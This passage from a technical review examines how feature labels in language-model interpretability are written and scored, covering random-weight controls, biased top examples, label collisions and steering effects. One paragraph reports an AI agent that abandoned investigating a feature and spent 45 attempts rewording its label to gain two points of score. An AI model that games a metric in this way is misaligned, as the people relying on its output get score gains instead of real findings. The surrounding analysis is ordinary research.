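One possible reason is that the scoring puts careful labels at a disadvantage. For a feature active on part of the phrase "so far", Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The human label, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59 per cent. For another feature, the human label described the causal effect, which was to predict a next word related to applications. That label scored 55 per cent, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5 per cent. A third human label, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, held up in manual testing but scored about 30 per cent. Random guessing should score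 about 50 per cent, so the judge was probably misapplying the label.

The other explanation is that many features have no clear meaning for a label to capture. More than 98 per cent of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found the weaker ones much noisier. The best label's score averaged 91.6 per cent when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, but 76.7 per cent when no token accounted for more than a tenth. Neither the agent nor the humans could beat Delphi, and Parkhamchuk and Payne took all this as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits how high the scores can go.

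Both explanations are probably right, but they explain different things. Messy features can explain why some features score lower than others. They can't easily explain why human labels scored 16 points below Delphi's, because both sets of labels described the same 27 features. The gap was almost entirely in detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the label, and nearly disappeared in the embedding score. This is consistent with the judge having trouble using qualified descriptions. It doesn't prove that the human labels were better, since that belief rests on the auditors' own criteria. Giving both sets of labels to human judges would help settle the question.

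The agent's behaviour is another reason not to optimise for the score. On one feature, it tested four theories, then stopped investigating and spent 45 attempts rewording its label to gain two percentage points. It seldom used steering, which was meant to show how a feature affects the output, because the results didn't improve its scores. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of label and keeping the one that scored highest.

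### Random models and random dictionaries

A control with random weights shows how much of a score could arise when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

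In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the fuzzing scores for the random versions were close to those for the trained ones. The scores still distinguished structure from noise. They fell almost to chance when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word was represented differently every time.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still responds to the same word in a consistent way. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "papers" or "tasks" in it, and a label that names the word is correct. The high score is then accurate, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

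Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, while most features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had a clear group of features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

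For the Dallas prompt, a good score for a feature active only on the word "Dallas" is therefore almost no evidence of what the model has learned. A "Texas" feature that is active on many of the state's cities, counties and newspapers does suggest that the model has learned something about Texas, because a network with fully random weights would not be expected to treat Houston and Lubbock alike. The model still might not use that feature to find the capital.

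Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made the dictionary partly random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. In their main control, each direction started out random and could move at most about 37 degrees from there. They calculated that if a model's true features point in arbitrary directions, the chance that this dictionary could contain any particular feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵.

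The partly random dictionary still did nearly as well as a normal one on Gemma-2-2B. Its labels averaged 0.87 on detection, compared with 0.90 for the normal dictionary. In a causal test, researchers change feature values so that the model's output, for example, places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The partly random dictionary scored 0.73 on this test, and the normal one scored 0.72.

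The word "random" can mislead here, because the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what detection measures. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. The normal dictionaries also reconstructed the model's activations better in all 30 comparisons with the controls, and had significantly better causal scores in 20 of the 30.

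Other tests separate real features from random ones more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which used a language model's features to predict the results of clinical trials, checked whether the features' names held up in testing. On one task, 46 per cent of the sparse features passed the standard test, about twice the 20 per cent for random directions. In a harder test, 25 per cent of the sparse features passed, about six times the 4 per cent for random directions.

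The controls show that a high average score alone doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the units a model computes with. To support that claim, the score must at least be clearly higher than a random baseline's. Neither control shows that sparse autoencoders fail to find real structure in trained models. Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. Attribution graphs usually rely on transcoders, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't test, so the size of transcoders' lead over a random baseline is an open question.

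### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the feature is incoherent or that the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried to separate these causes by leaving out the label. They also questioned whether a feature has to be easy to describe to be interpretable. In their view, it is enough if a person can look at examples and tell which ones belong.

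In their main test, a judge sees five short excerpts and tries to pick the odd one out. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth doesn't activate it. If the judge can tell which is the fifth, the other four must have something recognisable in common. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

Paulo and Belrose played the game themselves with 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model. They were right 65 per cent of the time overall, and 78 per cent of the time on the strongest activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, put the features in much the same order, with a correlation of about 0.85, but were usually lower than the human scores.

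They then compared these human results with label-based scores and found correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. So label-based scores only moderately track whether a feature makes sense to people. They also tried a test without labels, which uses a small embedding model to check whether the excerpts that activate a feature resemble one another. Its scores correlated with the human results at only 0.48. They suspect that the embeddings represent the whole excerpt rather than the word that activates the feature.

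Research on image models also supports some use of automated scores. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found in a user study that an automated label score reflected how good people thought the explanations were. The paper also found that standard measures of interpretability didn't agree with that score or with one another.

The odd-one-out test doesn't use an explainer, so it avoids errors that come from writing the label. But it can be too easy, because a random intruder will rarely resemble the other excerpts closely. With four excerpts about Texas and one about cooking, the intruder would be just as easy to spot if the feature responded to the whole American South. A feature for the word "papers" from a random network would probably pass easily too. The test also doesn't produce a name, so a researcher who wants to call a group of features "Texas" still has to get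 that name elsewhere.

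## How much does a label depend on the examples the explainer saw?

A feature's label usually comes from its top-activating examples, which are a biased sample. They show the feature only at its strongest, and they come from whatever text the researchers searched. An explainer can describe these examples accurately and still write a label that doesn't fit most of the text that activates the feature.

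### One neuron, several apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) demonstrated the problem before sparse features were in use. The researchers read the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, searching several text collections separately. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles in one collection, historical events with dates in another, and a third pattern elsewhere. The researchers found about 2.5 patterns per neuron on average. Someone who had searched only one collection would have had a clear label and little reason to doubt it.

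Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together, so the few sentences furthest along a direction will often resemble each other, even if the direction has no simple meaning. Random directions produced the same illusion. The other cause was that each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the sentences furthest along a direction form a different cluster in each collection.

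Sparse features may be less prone to this, because training favours directions that are inactive on most text. But their labels still depend on which collection of text the examples come from. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* took the ten most activating sentences for each feature from each of four collections. Some features were active in only some of the collections, and some had fewer than ten activating sentences to show the explainer.

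A feature's top recorded examples may activate it far less than other text can. In *SAEExplainer*, a feature for the programming language Dart had a recorded maximum activation of 80.6 on Neuronpedia, but a newly written sentence about Dart reached 135.5. A feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles had a recorded maximum of 3.0, but an invented list of such titles reached 12.4.

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied 512 features from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B. They trained a copy of the model to take in a direction and write text that activates it strongly. For about 30 per cent of the features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

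### Below the top of the range

Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 excerpts, at strengths between 0 and 10, and its strongest activations are all on text about Texas. The numbers are invented.

| Strength | Excerpts | About Texas | What the others are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 20 | 20 (100%) | – |
| 6–8 | 80 | 72 (90%) | Oklahoma |
| 4–6 | 200 | 120 (60%) | Oklahoma, New Mexico |
| 2–4 | 300 | 90 (30%) | neighbouring states, cattle ranching |
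| 0–2 | 400 | 40 (10%) | ranching, oil, assorted place names |

An explainer given the top ten excerpts will produce the label "Texas (state)", which fits all ten. But the label fits only 342 of the 1,000 excerpts, or 34 per cent, and 58 per cent of a sample drawn equally from the five bands. Parkhamchuk and Payne found in their audit that real features are also mostly active at strengths below those of their top examples.

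A feature's contribution to later computation is proportional to its activation, so an excerpt at strength 9 should arguably count nine times as much as one at strength 1. If each excerpt is weighted by the midpoint of its band, text about Texas accounts for 52 per cent of the feature's total activation. The label does better under this weighting, but it still leaves out nearly half of the feature's activation.

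Showing the explainer excerpts from every band would change the label, perhaps to "Texas and neighbouring states, ranching and oil". This label covers far more of the feature's activity, but it is too broad for the strongest activations, which are only about Texas. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples were specific but missed much of the rest of the range, while labels written from the whole range could become too broad. A test that uses only top examples can't show what a label misses at weaker activations, so the researchers divided each feature's activations into ten groups by strength and sampled from all of them.

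Some newer work combines the two kinds of evidence. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer is given up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quarter of the feature's range. The judge is then given excerpts from all four quarters, taken from different articles. Two models from different companies write the labels, and each judges the other's. This setup guards against several of the problems described so far, but the explainer still has to fit all its examples into one description.

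### Writing new text to fit a label

Writing new text to fit a label can also show that the label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* did this with the web development label that failed on the Dart feature, and such failures were common. The paper measured how often texts written from a label activated the feature, using six sets of features, two from each of three models. Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini, succeeded 16 to 38 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 56 per cent for labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stronger models also used Neuronpedia's example-based method, so some of the default labels' failures were due to the weaker explainer rather than the examples. The paper's own explainer, which was trained on whether its labels produced activating text, reached 27 to 58 per cent.

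The explainer's labels usually improved by becoming narrower. For one feature, an early version produced the label "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After more training, the explainer produced a label that described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, with mentions of cancelled ships and their fates. All the texts written from that label activated the feature.

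This kind of test can't show that a label is too narrow. Texts written to fit EleutherAI's label "*stop* after *don't*", for instance, would all activate the feature, so they would never reveal that it is also active on "stop" after "won't".

### When a feature stays silent

If a feature stays inactive on a text that fits its label, the problem could be the feature rather than the label. For example, a feature might be active on some texts about watermelons but inactive on others that are equally about watermelons. Even a perfect explainer would struggle to describe such a feature.

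Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two possibilities by leaving the label out. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts: the ten most activating and five others sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They marked the activating words and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write new texts that kept what the excerpts had in common and varied only in the ways the excerpts did. They then ran ten of the new texts through the model being studied. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these texts on which it is active.

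Leaving out the labels also made the test a fairer measure of the features. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the excerpts, and the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature. They believe this happened because the labels were sometimes too general.

They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 whose labels had an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Eight were active on none, though for three of those this was possibly because the trigger came at the very start of the text.

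The researchers checked by hand whether the generated texts were just poor imitations. Annotators compared each text with the feature's real examples, without knowing where the text came from. They judged 79 per cent of the generated texts that did not activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating excerpts.

About 6 per cent of the well-labelled features were therefore inactive on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. The rate across the whole dictionary could be higher, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that were often inactive in shortened excerpts, as features that depend on distant tokens would be. These filters removed most of the 10,000 features they had sampled.

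Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is that training rewards sparsity. If a dictionary has features for both "mathematics" and "algebra", training can reduce the number of active features by leaving "mathematics" inactive whenever "algebra" is active. A larger dictionary has more room for specific features like "algebra". Tian and colleagues did not test transcoders, but transcoder training also rewards sparsity, so transcoders could have the same problem.

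Low sensitivity limits how far a circuit finding extends beyond one prompt. A "Texas" feature might be active when the prompt mentions Dallas but inactive when it mentions Houston. The graph for the Dallas prompt could still be right, but it wouldn't show how the model finds the capital of Texas in general.

### Labels from generated text and from directions

Since the explainer's usual evidence is biased, researchers have tried replacing it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave an explainer the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts for each feature, and compared the resulting labels with labels based on corpus excerpts. In a detection test, the judge accepted 38 per cent of the activating excerpts with labels based on generated text, and 71 per cent with labels based on the corpus. The labels from generated text were too narrow, although they were better at ruling out excerpts that didn't activate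 the feature.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated texts. By their measure, eight generated texts were equivalent to 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for corpus excerpts. But choosing generated texts for variety instead of activation strength didn't close the gap, so variety among the available texts can't be the whole explanation. The generator learned to make activations as strong as possible, which probably exaggerates the bias that top-activating examples already have. About 11 per cent of features also stayed inactive on a typical batch of eight generated texts. Failures were much more common for features that respond to lists and tables than for those that respond to topics.

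Another approach is to write the label without showing the explainer any text that activates the feature. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models to describe a feature from its direction. They add the direction to the model's activations at one layer while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. The later layers, which they trained for this task, then turn the altered activations into a short label.

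The best version of the new method agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52 to 81 per cent of features, depending on the test set. Without the training, agreement was below 3 per cent. Some of the disagreements favour the new method. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the direction-based label was "forever". The word "forever" activated the feature most strongly in every example, so the shorter label was probably more accurate.

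A label from a direction still depends indirectly on examples, because Meng and colleagues trained the explainer on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels, which came from top-activating examples. They filtered out the poor labels, but warn that the explainer may still inherit errors. A bias that affects most of the training labels would probably survive the filtering and raise the agreement score, because the reference labels share it. The researchers also had to go back to the top-activating examples to judge whether "forever" was the better label. A label from a direction is most useful as a second opinion on a label from examples, especially when the two differ and someone can test both on new text.

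### Near misses

Even good examples of text that activates a feature may not show the explainer which similar text leaves it inactive. If a feature is active only on watermelons, the label "fruit" can score 100 per cent on detection when the inactive excerpts are about football and tax law, but only 50 per cent when they are about pineapples and peaches.

To test labels, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) searches for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. These near misses refuted overly broad labels more effectively and exposed biases in existing labelling methods. The harder test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses excerpts that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the labelled feature. Close counterexamples also matter for more abstract labels,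 because a supposed "reasoning" feature may track cues that merely accompany reasoning, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found.

Ma and colleagues also made two changes to how the explainer writes labels, and both improved the labels. The explainer can split a label into components, so a feature with several unrelated triggers doesn't need one vague phrase to cover them all. It then revises the label in steps, exploring alternatives as branches of a tree.

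Near misses, which are similar texts that leave the feature inactive, can't catch every bad label. The invented "Texas (state)" label would pass because the feature is active on text about Texas and the label correctly excludes the near misses. But the label is too narrow, since the feature also activates more weakly on text about Oklahoma and cattle ranching, and only those weaker examples would reveal the error. A good test therefore needs both near misses and examples from across the feature's activation range.

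### The feature's strength on the traced prompt

A weakly active feature can survive the pruning of an attribution graph if its connection weights are large. The graph will show the feature with the same label it would have if it were fully active.

Suppose the feature in the invented example activates at strength 3 on the Dallas prompt. Its label comes from excerpts with strengths between 8 and 10, which are all about Texas. Between 2 and 4, only 30 per cent of the text is about Texas. At strength 3, the feature may therefore indicate only that the text is about that part of the country, which would not be enough to choose Austin over Oklahoma City. The label would still look right, because Dallas is in Texas. Before relying on it, a reader of the graph can compare the feature's strength on the prompt with its usual range and read excerpts from the same part of that range.

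## Does a label single out one feature?

A label that fits all the text on which a feature is active may fit dozens of other features equally well. McCann calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of the more familiar problem in which one neuron or feature responds to several unrelated things. Descriptive collision matters in circuit analysis because a statement such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" implies that there is only one such feature.

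### 722 labels written by people

McCann counted repeated labels in a public collection of 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Researchers had labelled the features by hand for an earlier project on circuits, using only 235 different labels. 593 features (82.1 per cent) shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features. McCann says these came from 18 layers, but a table in the paper gives 18 as the number of layer-and-component combinations, so there may be fewer layers.

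The people who wrote the labels knew that some of these features differed. In their notes on the "plural nouns" features, they mention "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages", and write that some of the features predict "are" or "were". A graph that displays only the short label omits these details.

The 82 per cent figure describes a collection of 722 features and is not an estimate for a whole dictionary. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels are about singular and plural, and features that concern the same subject are more likely to share a label. But McCann counted only exact matches, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels. The collection is also a tiny part of the dictionaries it came from, so a label that is unique in the collection might not be unique in the dictionaries.

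McCann has not measured how often automated labels collide, but expects it to be at least as often, since these annotators could study each feature for as long as they liked, while automated explainers see only a few examples. *SAEExplainer* has some related evidence. It compared 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B in pairs, took the 10 per cent of pairs with the least similar directions, and checked how many were also among the 10 per cent with the most similar labels. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be about 10 per cent. It was 15.9 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7 per cent for labels by Claude, and 3.7 per cent for labels by the paper's own explainer.

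In one of these pairs, Neuronpedia's labels were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The paper's explainer described the first feature as responding to HTML and CSS styling, and the second as responding to code that fills and updates databases. The comparison didn't include human labels, so it doesn't test McCann's prediction, but it suggests that a better explainer can reduce the overlap.

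### How much does a label narrow things down?

McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features have the same label, someone who reads it still needs log₂ n bits to know which feature it refers to. The average over all the features is

bits left = Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

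where the sum runs over the 235 labels. A label that belongs to only one feature adds nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0. "Plural nouns" adds

(101 / 722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.14 × 6.66 ≈ 0.93 bits

The total is 2.85 bits, and this one label accounts for about a third of it. The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70 per cent of the 9.50 needed to identify a feature. Since 2^2.85 is about 7.2, a reader who knows the label is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely features.

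Individual cases vary widely around that average. The label picks out a single feature in 129 cases and leaves 101 candidates in another 101 cases. McCann's list of the most common labels also implies that, for a randomly chosen feature, the expected number of features with its label is more than 20.

The 722 features have only 235 labels. This seems more likely to be because annotators reuse the same general phrases, since nothing in their task requires them to tell similar features apart, than just because the labels are short. McCann partly blames the labels' length, which averages about three words, but three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can make a trillion combinations. Even if very few of those mean anything, length alone can't explain the collisions.

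### Why detection scores miss the problem

A detection test involves only one feature and its label. McCann proves that two features with the same label will get the same score if they are active on the same test excerpts. This is true almost by definition, and no description of the activating text could tell such features apart anyway.

In practice, the problem is features that overlap only partly. Suppose one feature is active on text about Texan cities and another on text about the state's government, and both are labeled "Texas (state)". If the labels are scored using random inactive excerpts, both will score well, even though they don't tell a reader which feature is which.

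McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether a label singles out one feature. For each labelled feature, the tester finds several neighbours, the features whose activity overlaps with it most. The overlap is the number of texts that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one. The tester then collects pairs of texts for each neighbour. One text in each pair activates the labelled feature but not the neighbour, and the other does the reverse. The judge sees the label and estimates how likely each text is to activate the labelled feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the text that does activate it.

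In the Texas example, one pair might match a sentence about flights from Houston to Lubbock with another about a vote in the state senate. The label "Texas (state)" gives the judge no good reason to prefer the first, so over many pairs the score should be close to 0.5. The label "cities in Texas" should score much higher. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test needs 32 pairs per feature, so it takes far more compute than ordinary detection.

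McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01. This correction would be easy to get around, because adding a different irrelevant word to each label would make every label unique.

McCann did not test the discrimination score at scale. The paper describes the procedure but doesn't report any results from a judge. It also doesn't say how much the score would change if the tester chose neighbours differently, such as by how similar their directions are.

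### Tests against similar features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test close to the one McCann proposed. The researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen features from a Gemma-2-2B dictionary and measured how often a judge rated an excerpt that activates the feature above one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The score was 0.83 in the ordinary test, where the inactive excerpts were random, and 0.71 in a harder test, where they activated a feature with a similar direction. The harder test gave a lower score in all eight models tested, and also when the explainer and the judge swapped roles. The labels still helped the judge to separate a feature from its neighbours, but much less than the ordinary test suggested.

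*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) made detection harder by choosing inactive excerpts similar in meaning to the activating ones. Testing a label on these excerpts doesn't show whether it fits another feature better. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues say the strongest evidence for a description includes showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

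Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to tell features apart using only their labels. While replicating some of Anthropic's results on features and steering with Llama 3.1 8B, they found five features in layer 18 whose automated labels mentioned coffee or coffee culture. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should activate that feature in particular, such as "Espresso diplomacy" and "Caffeine capitalism" for "references to coffee and its cultural significance". They then measured how strongly all five features responded to each set, rescaling the activations to make the features comparable.

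| Words chosen to fit the label | Response of the intended feature | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38, from "coffee-related experiences" |
| coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02, from the intended feature |
| coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81, from "cafés and coffee culture" |
| cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18, from the intended feature |
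| coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16, from "coffee and related terms" |

For only two of the five sets did the intended feature respond more strongly than the others, and for one of those the difference was small. Ronge and colleagues concluded that the labels could not distinguish the features, although the label for cafés did fairly well.

This test was small, and some failures may have come from wrong labels rather than overlapping ones. The feature labelled as responding to wine and coffee was mostly active after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", and "cup of poison" activated it too. Isolated words like "Merlot" and "Espresso" were therefore unlikely to activate it much, whatever the other four features did.

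### The same label in different layers

Of the 106 labels that McCann found on more than one feature, 60 appeared in more than one place in the model. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, so two features with the same label in different layers are separate units. They may carry the same information forward or do different things with it.

Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features across Llama's 32 layers whose labels mentioned coffee. They examined three with the same label, "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29. The one in layer 29 was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin".

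Despite their shared label, the three features also had different effects when the researchers used them to steer the model's completion of "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model named a margarita. At a steering strength of 5, the layer 6 feature produced a garbled string of the word "coffee", the layer 19 feature produced fluent sentences about drinking coffee, and the layer 29 feature left the answer as a margarita. At a strength of 10, the layer 29 feature also produced coffee. Some of these differences could come from the size of the intervention or from how many layers were left to process it, so they don't prove that the features have different roles.

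The "Texas" supernode in the annotated Gemma graph has the same ambiguity, since it contains features from layers 14 and 20. These features might belong to different stages, with the earlier one registering that Dallas is in Texas and the later one preparing the model to say the state's name. They might also do the same job, and the label "Texas" fits both possibilities.

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to refer to features by their location and to state their activity and effect separately. For example, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes feature 0:mlp:47 as distinctively active on plural nouns for living things, and as partly responsible for later verbs being plural. The researchers supported such claims about effects with causal measurements, so those claims don't depend on a label.

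### Is a group of features the right unit?

A defender of labels could reply that a label doesn't need to single out one feature. A model may represent the same concept many times, and McCann accepts that some collisions may reflect this redundancy. If 20 features do the same job, giving them all the same label is correct, and a circuit diagram should show the group.

Individual features often fail to reappear when researchers train a new dictionary on the same model from a different random start. In five of the models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, only 47 to 63 per cent of features had a close match in a second dictionary. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the spaces features span together are largely the same from one run to the next. A label that described such a space could be more useful than one that identified a single feature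 in one dictionary.

Redundancy would also explain why removing one feature often does little. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. They note that other features may carry the same information, and that the model can recover it from other tokens. Ablating a feature that has no role would also change nothing.

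Ablating the features as a group can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose five features have the label "plural nouns". If ablating any one of them lowers the probability of "are" by 1 percentage point, but ablating all five lowers it by 40, they are probably redundant. If ablating one particular feature lowers the probability by 38 points, the other four share its label but contribute little to the prediction on that prompt.

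The effect of ablating the group also needs a baseline, because ablating any five active features may do some damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated sets of features that seemed to help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It also ablated 20 random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly. The selected sets contributed more to the model's performance than the random ones. This shows that a set matters for the task, but not that its features do the same thing.

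To show that, researchers would need to find that the members affect the same later features in the same way, or that one can replace another. Features in the same layer with nearly identical directions are good candidates, because they add nearly the same thing to the model's activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that such duplicates were more common among the features that contribute most to a dictionary's total activation. It treats them as a flaw in the dictionary, but they are also the easiest features to group.

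Features in different layers need a further test, because successive steps can look like redundant copies. Researchers could change the earlier feature while holding the later one at its original value. If the change no longer affects the answer, the earlier feature was acting through the later one, and the two may be successive steps rather than copies.

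## Does knowing what activates a feature tell us what it does?

A feature can affect the model's output in a way that the text activating it doesn't suggest. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is mainly active on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both observations. But an explainer given only the activating text would probably produce a label like "business competition". Seven of the 50 labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit had this kind of fault.

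### Labels based on effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels with labels based on a feature's effect on the output. One method uses only the feature's direction. A model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final activation by a large matrix, and the same calculation works on a feature's direction:

token scores = W × norm(d)

Here d is the feature's direction, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This method takes very little compute, but it ignores everything the later layers do.

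Another method takes those layers into account. The researchers ran the model on 32 short random passages, held the feature at a high value, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most on average. The explainer then wrote a label from those tokens.

Each label faced two tests. In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the labelled feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A judge read the three sets of generated text and picked the one that seemed to match the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

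Labels based on activating text did better on the input test, and labels based on a feature's effects did better on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. The explainer in Patel and colleagues' pipeline already uses such a combination.

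The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the effect-based label was a more general version of the other, and for another 23 per cent the two described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. For the remaining 13 per cent, the labels had no clear relation. Disagreement may be more common among features in general, because this sample left out labels that had failed a test.

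Labels based on effects still provide little information about a feature's influence on later features. For example, amplifying a "Texas" feature on random passages unrelated to capitals wouldn't show that it activates "say Austin" features on the Dallas prompt.

### Which features are useful for steering?

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a feature's activating text matches its effect. They used the matrix method above to find the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes, then gave the feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured roughly how much more likely the top-ranked token from the list became.

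Feature 9508 in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", and its list of promoted tokens also contains variants of "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The activating text and the promoted tokens matched, but both were misleading about what the model would write.

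Few of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled from Gemma-2 2B and 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. In a band of layers between them, both scores were low. Arad and colleagues suggest that features there may play intermediate roles, the ones circuit analysts most want to identify. One of the two "Texas" features mentioned earlier is in this band, at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B's 26, although it comes from a transcoder and Arad and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders.

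Choosing features with high output scores made steering more effective. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, the best selection scored 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 in another, about three times the published results for sparse autoencoders. Part of that gain came from differences in experimental setup, because Arad and colleagues' runs without selection already scored 0.293 and 0.387. Selection raised those scores by about 86 and 21 per cent.

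Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* whether dictionaries with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and measured interpretability with a detection score. For the steering score, another judge rated whether the steered text expressed the feature's labelled concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

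The rankings of the 90 autoencoders by interpretability score and by steering score had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers then selected features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which at least doubled the average steering scores. Among these features, the correlation fell to 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero.

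This result undermines the practice of choosing an autoencoder by its explanation scores and assuming that its features will have the effects their labels suggest. It doesn't show that a well-labelled feature is no better for steering than a badly labelled one, because each of the 90 data points is the average for a whole autoencoder. The confidence interval also allows for a weak positive relation, and one of the five autoencoder designs, TopK, kept a correlation of 0.47.

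### The same feature can have different effects

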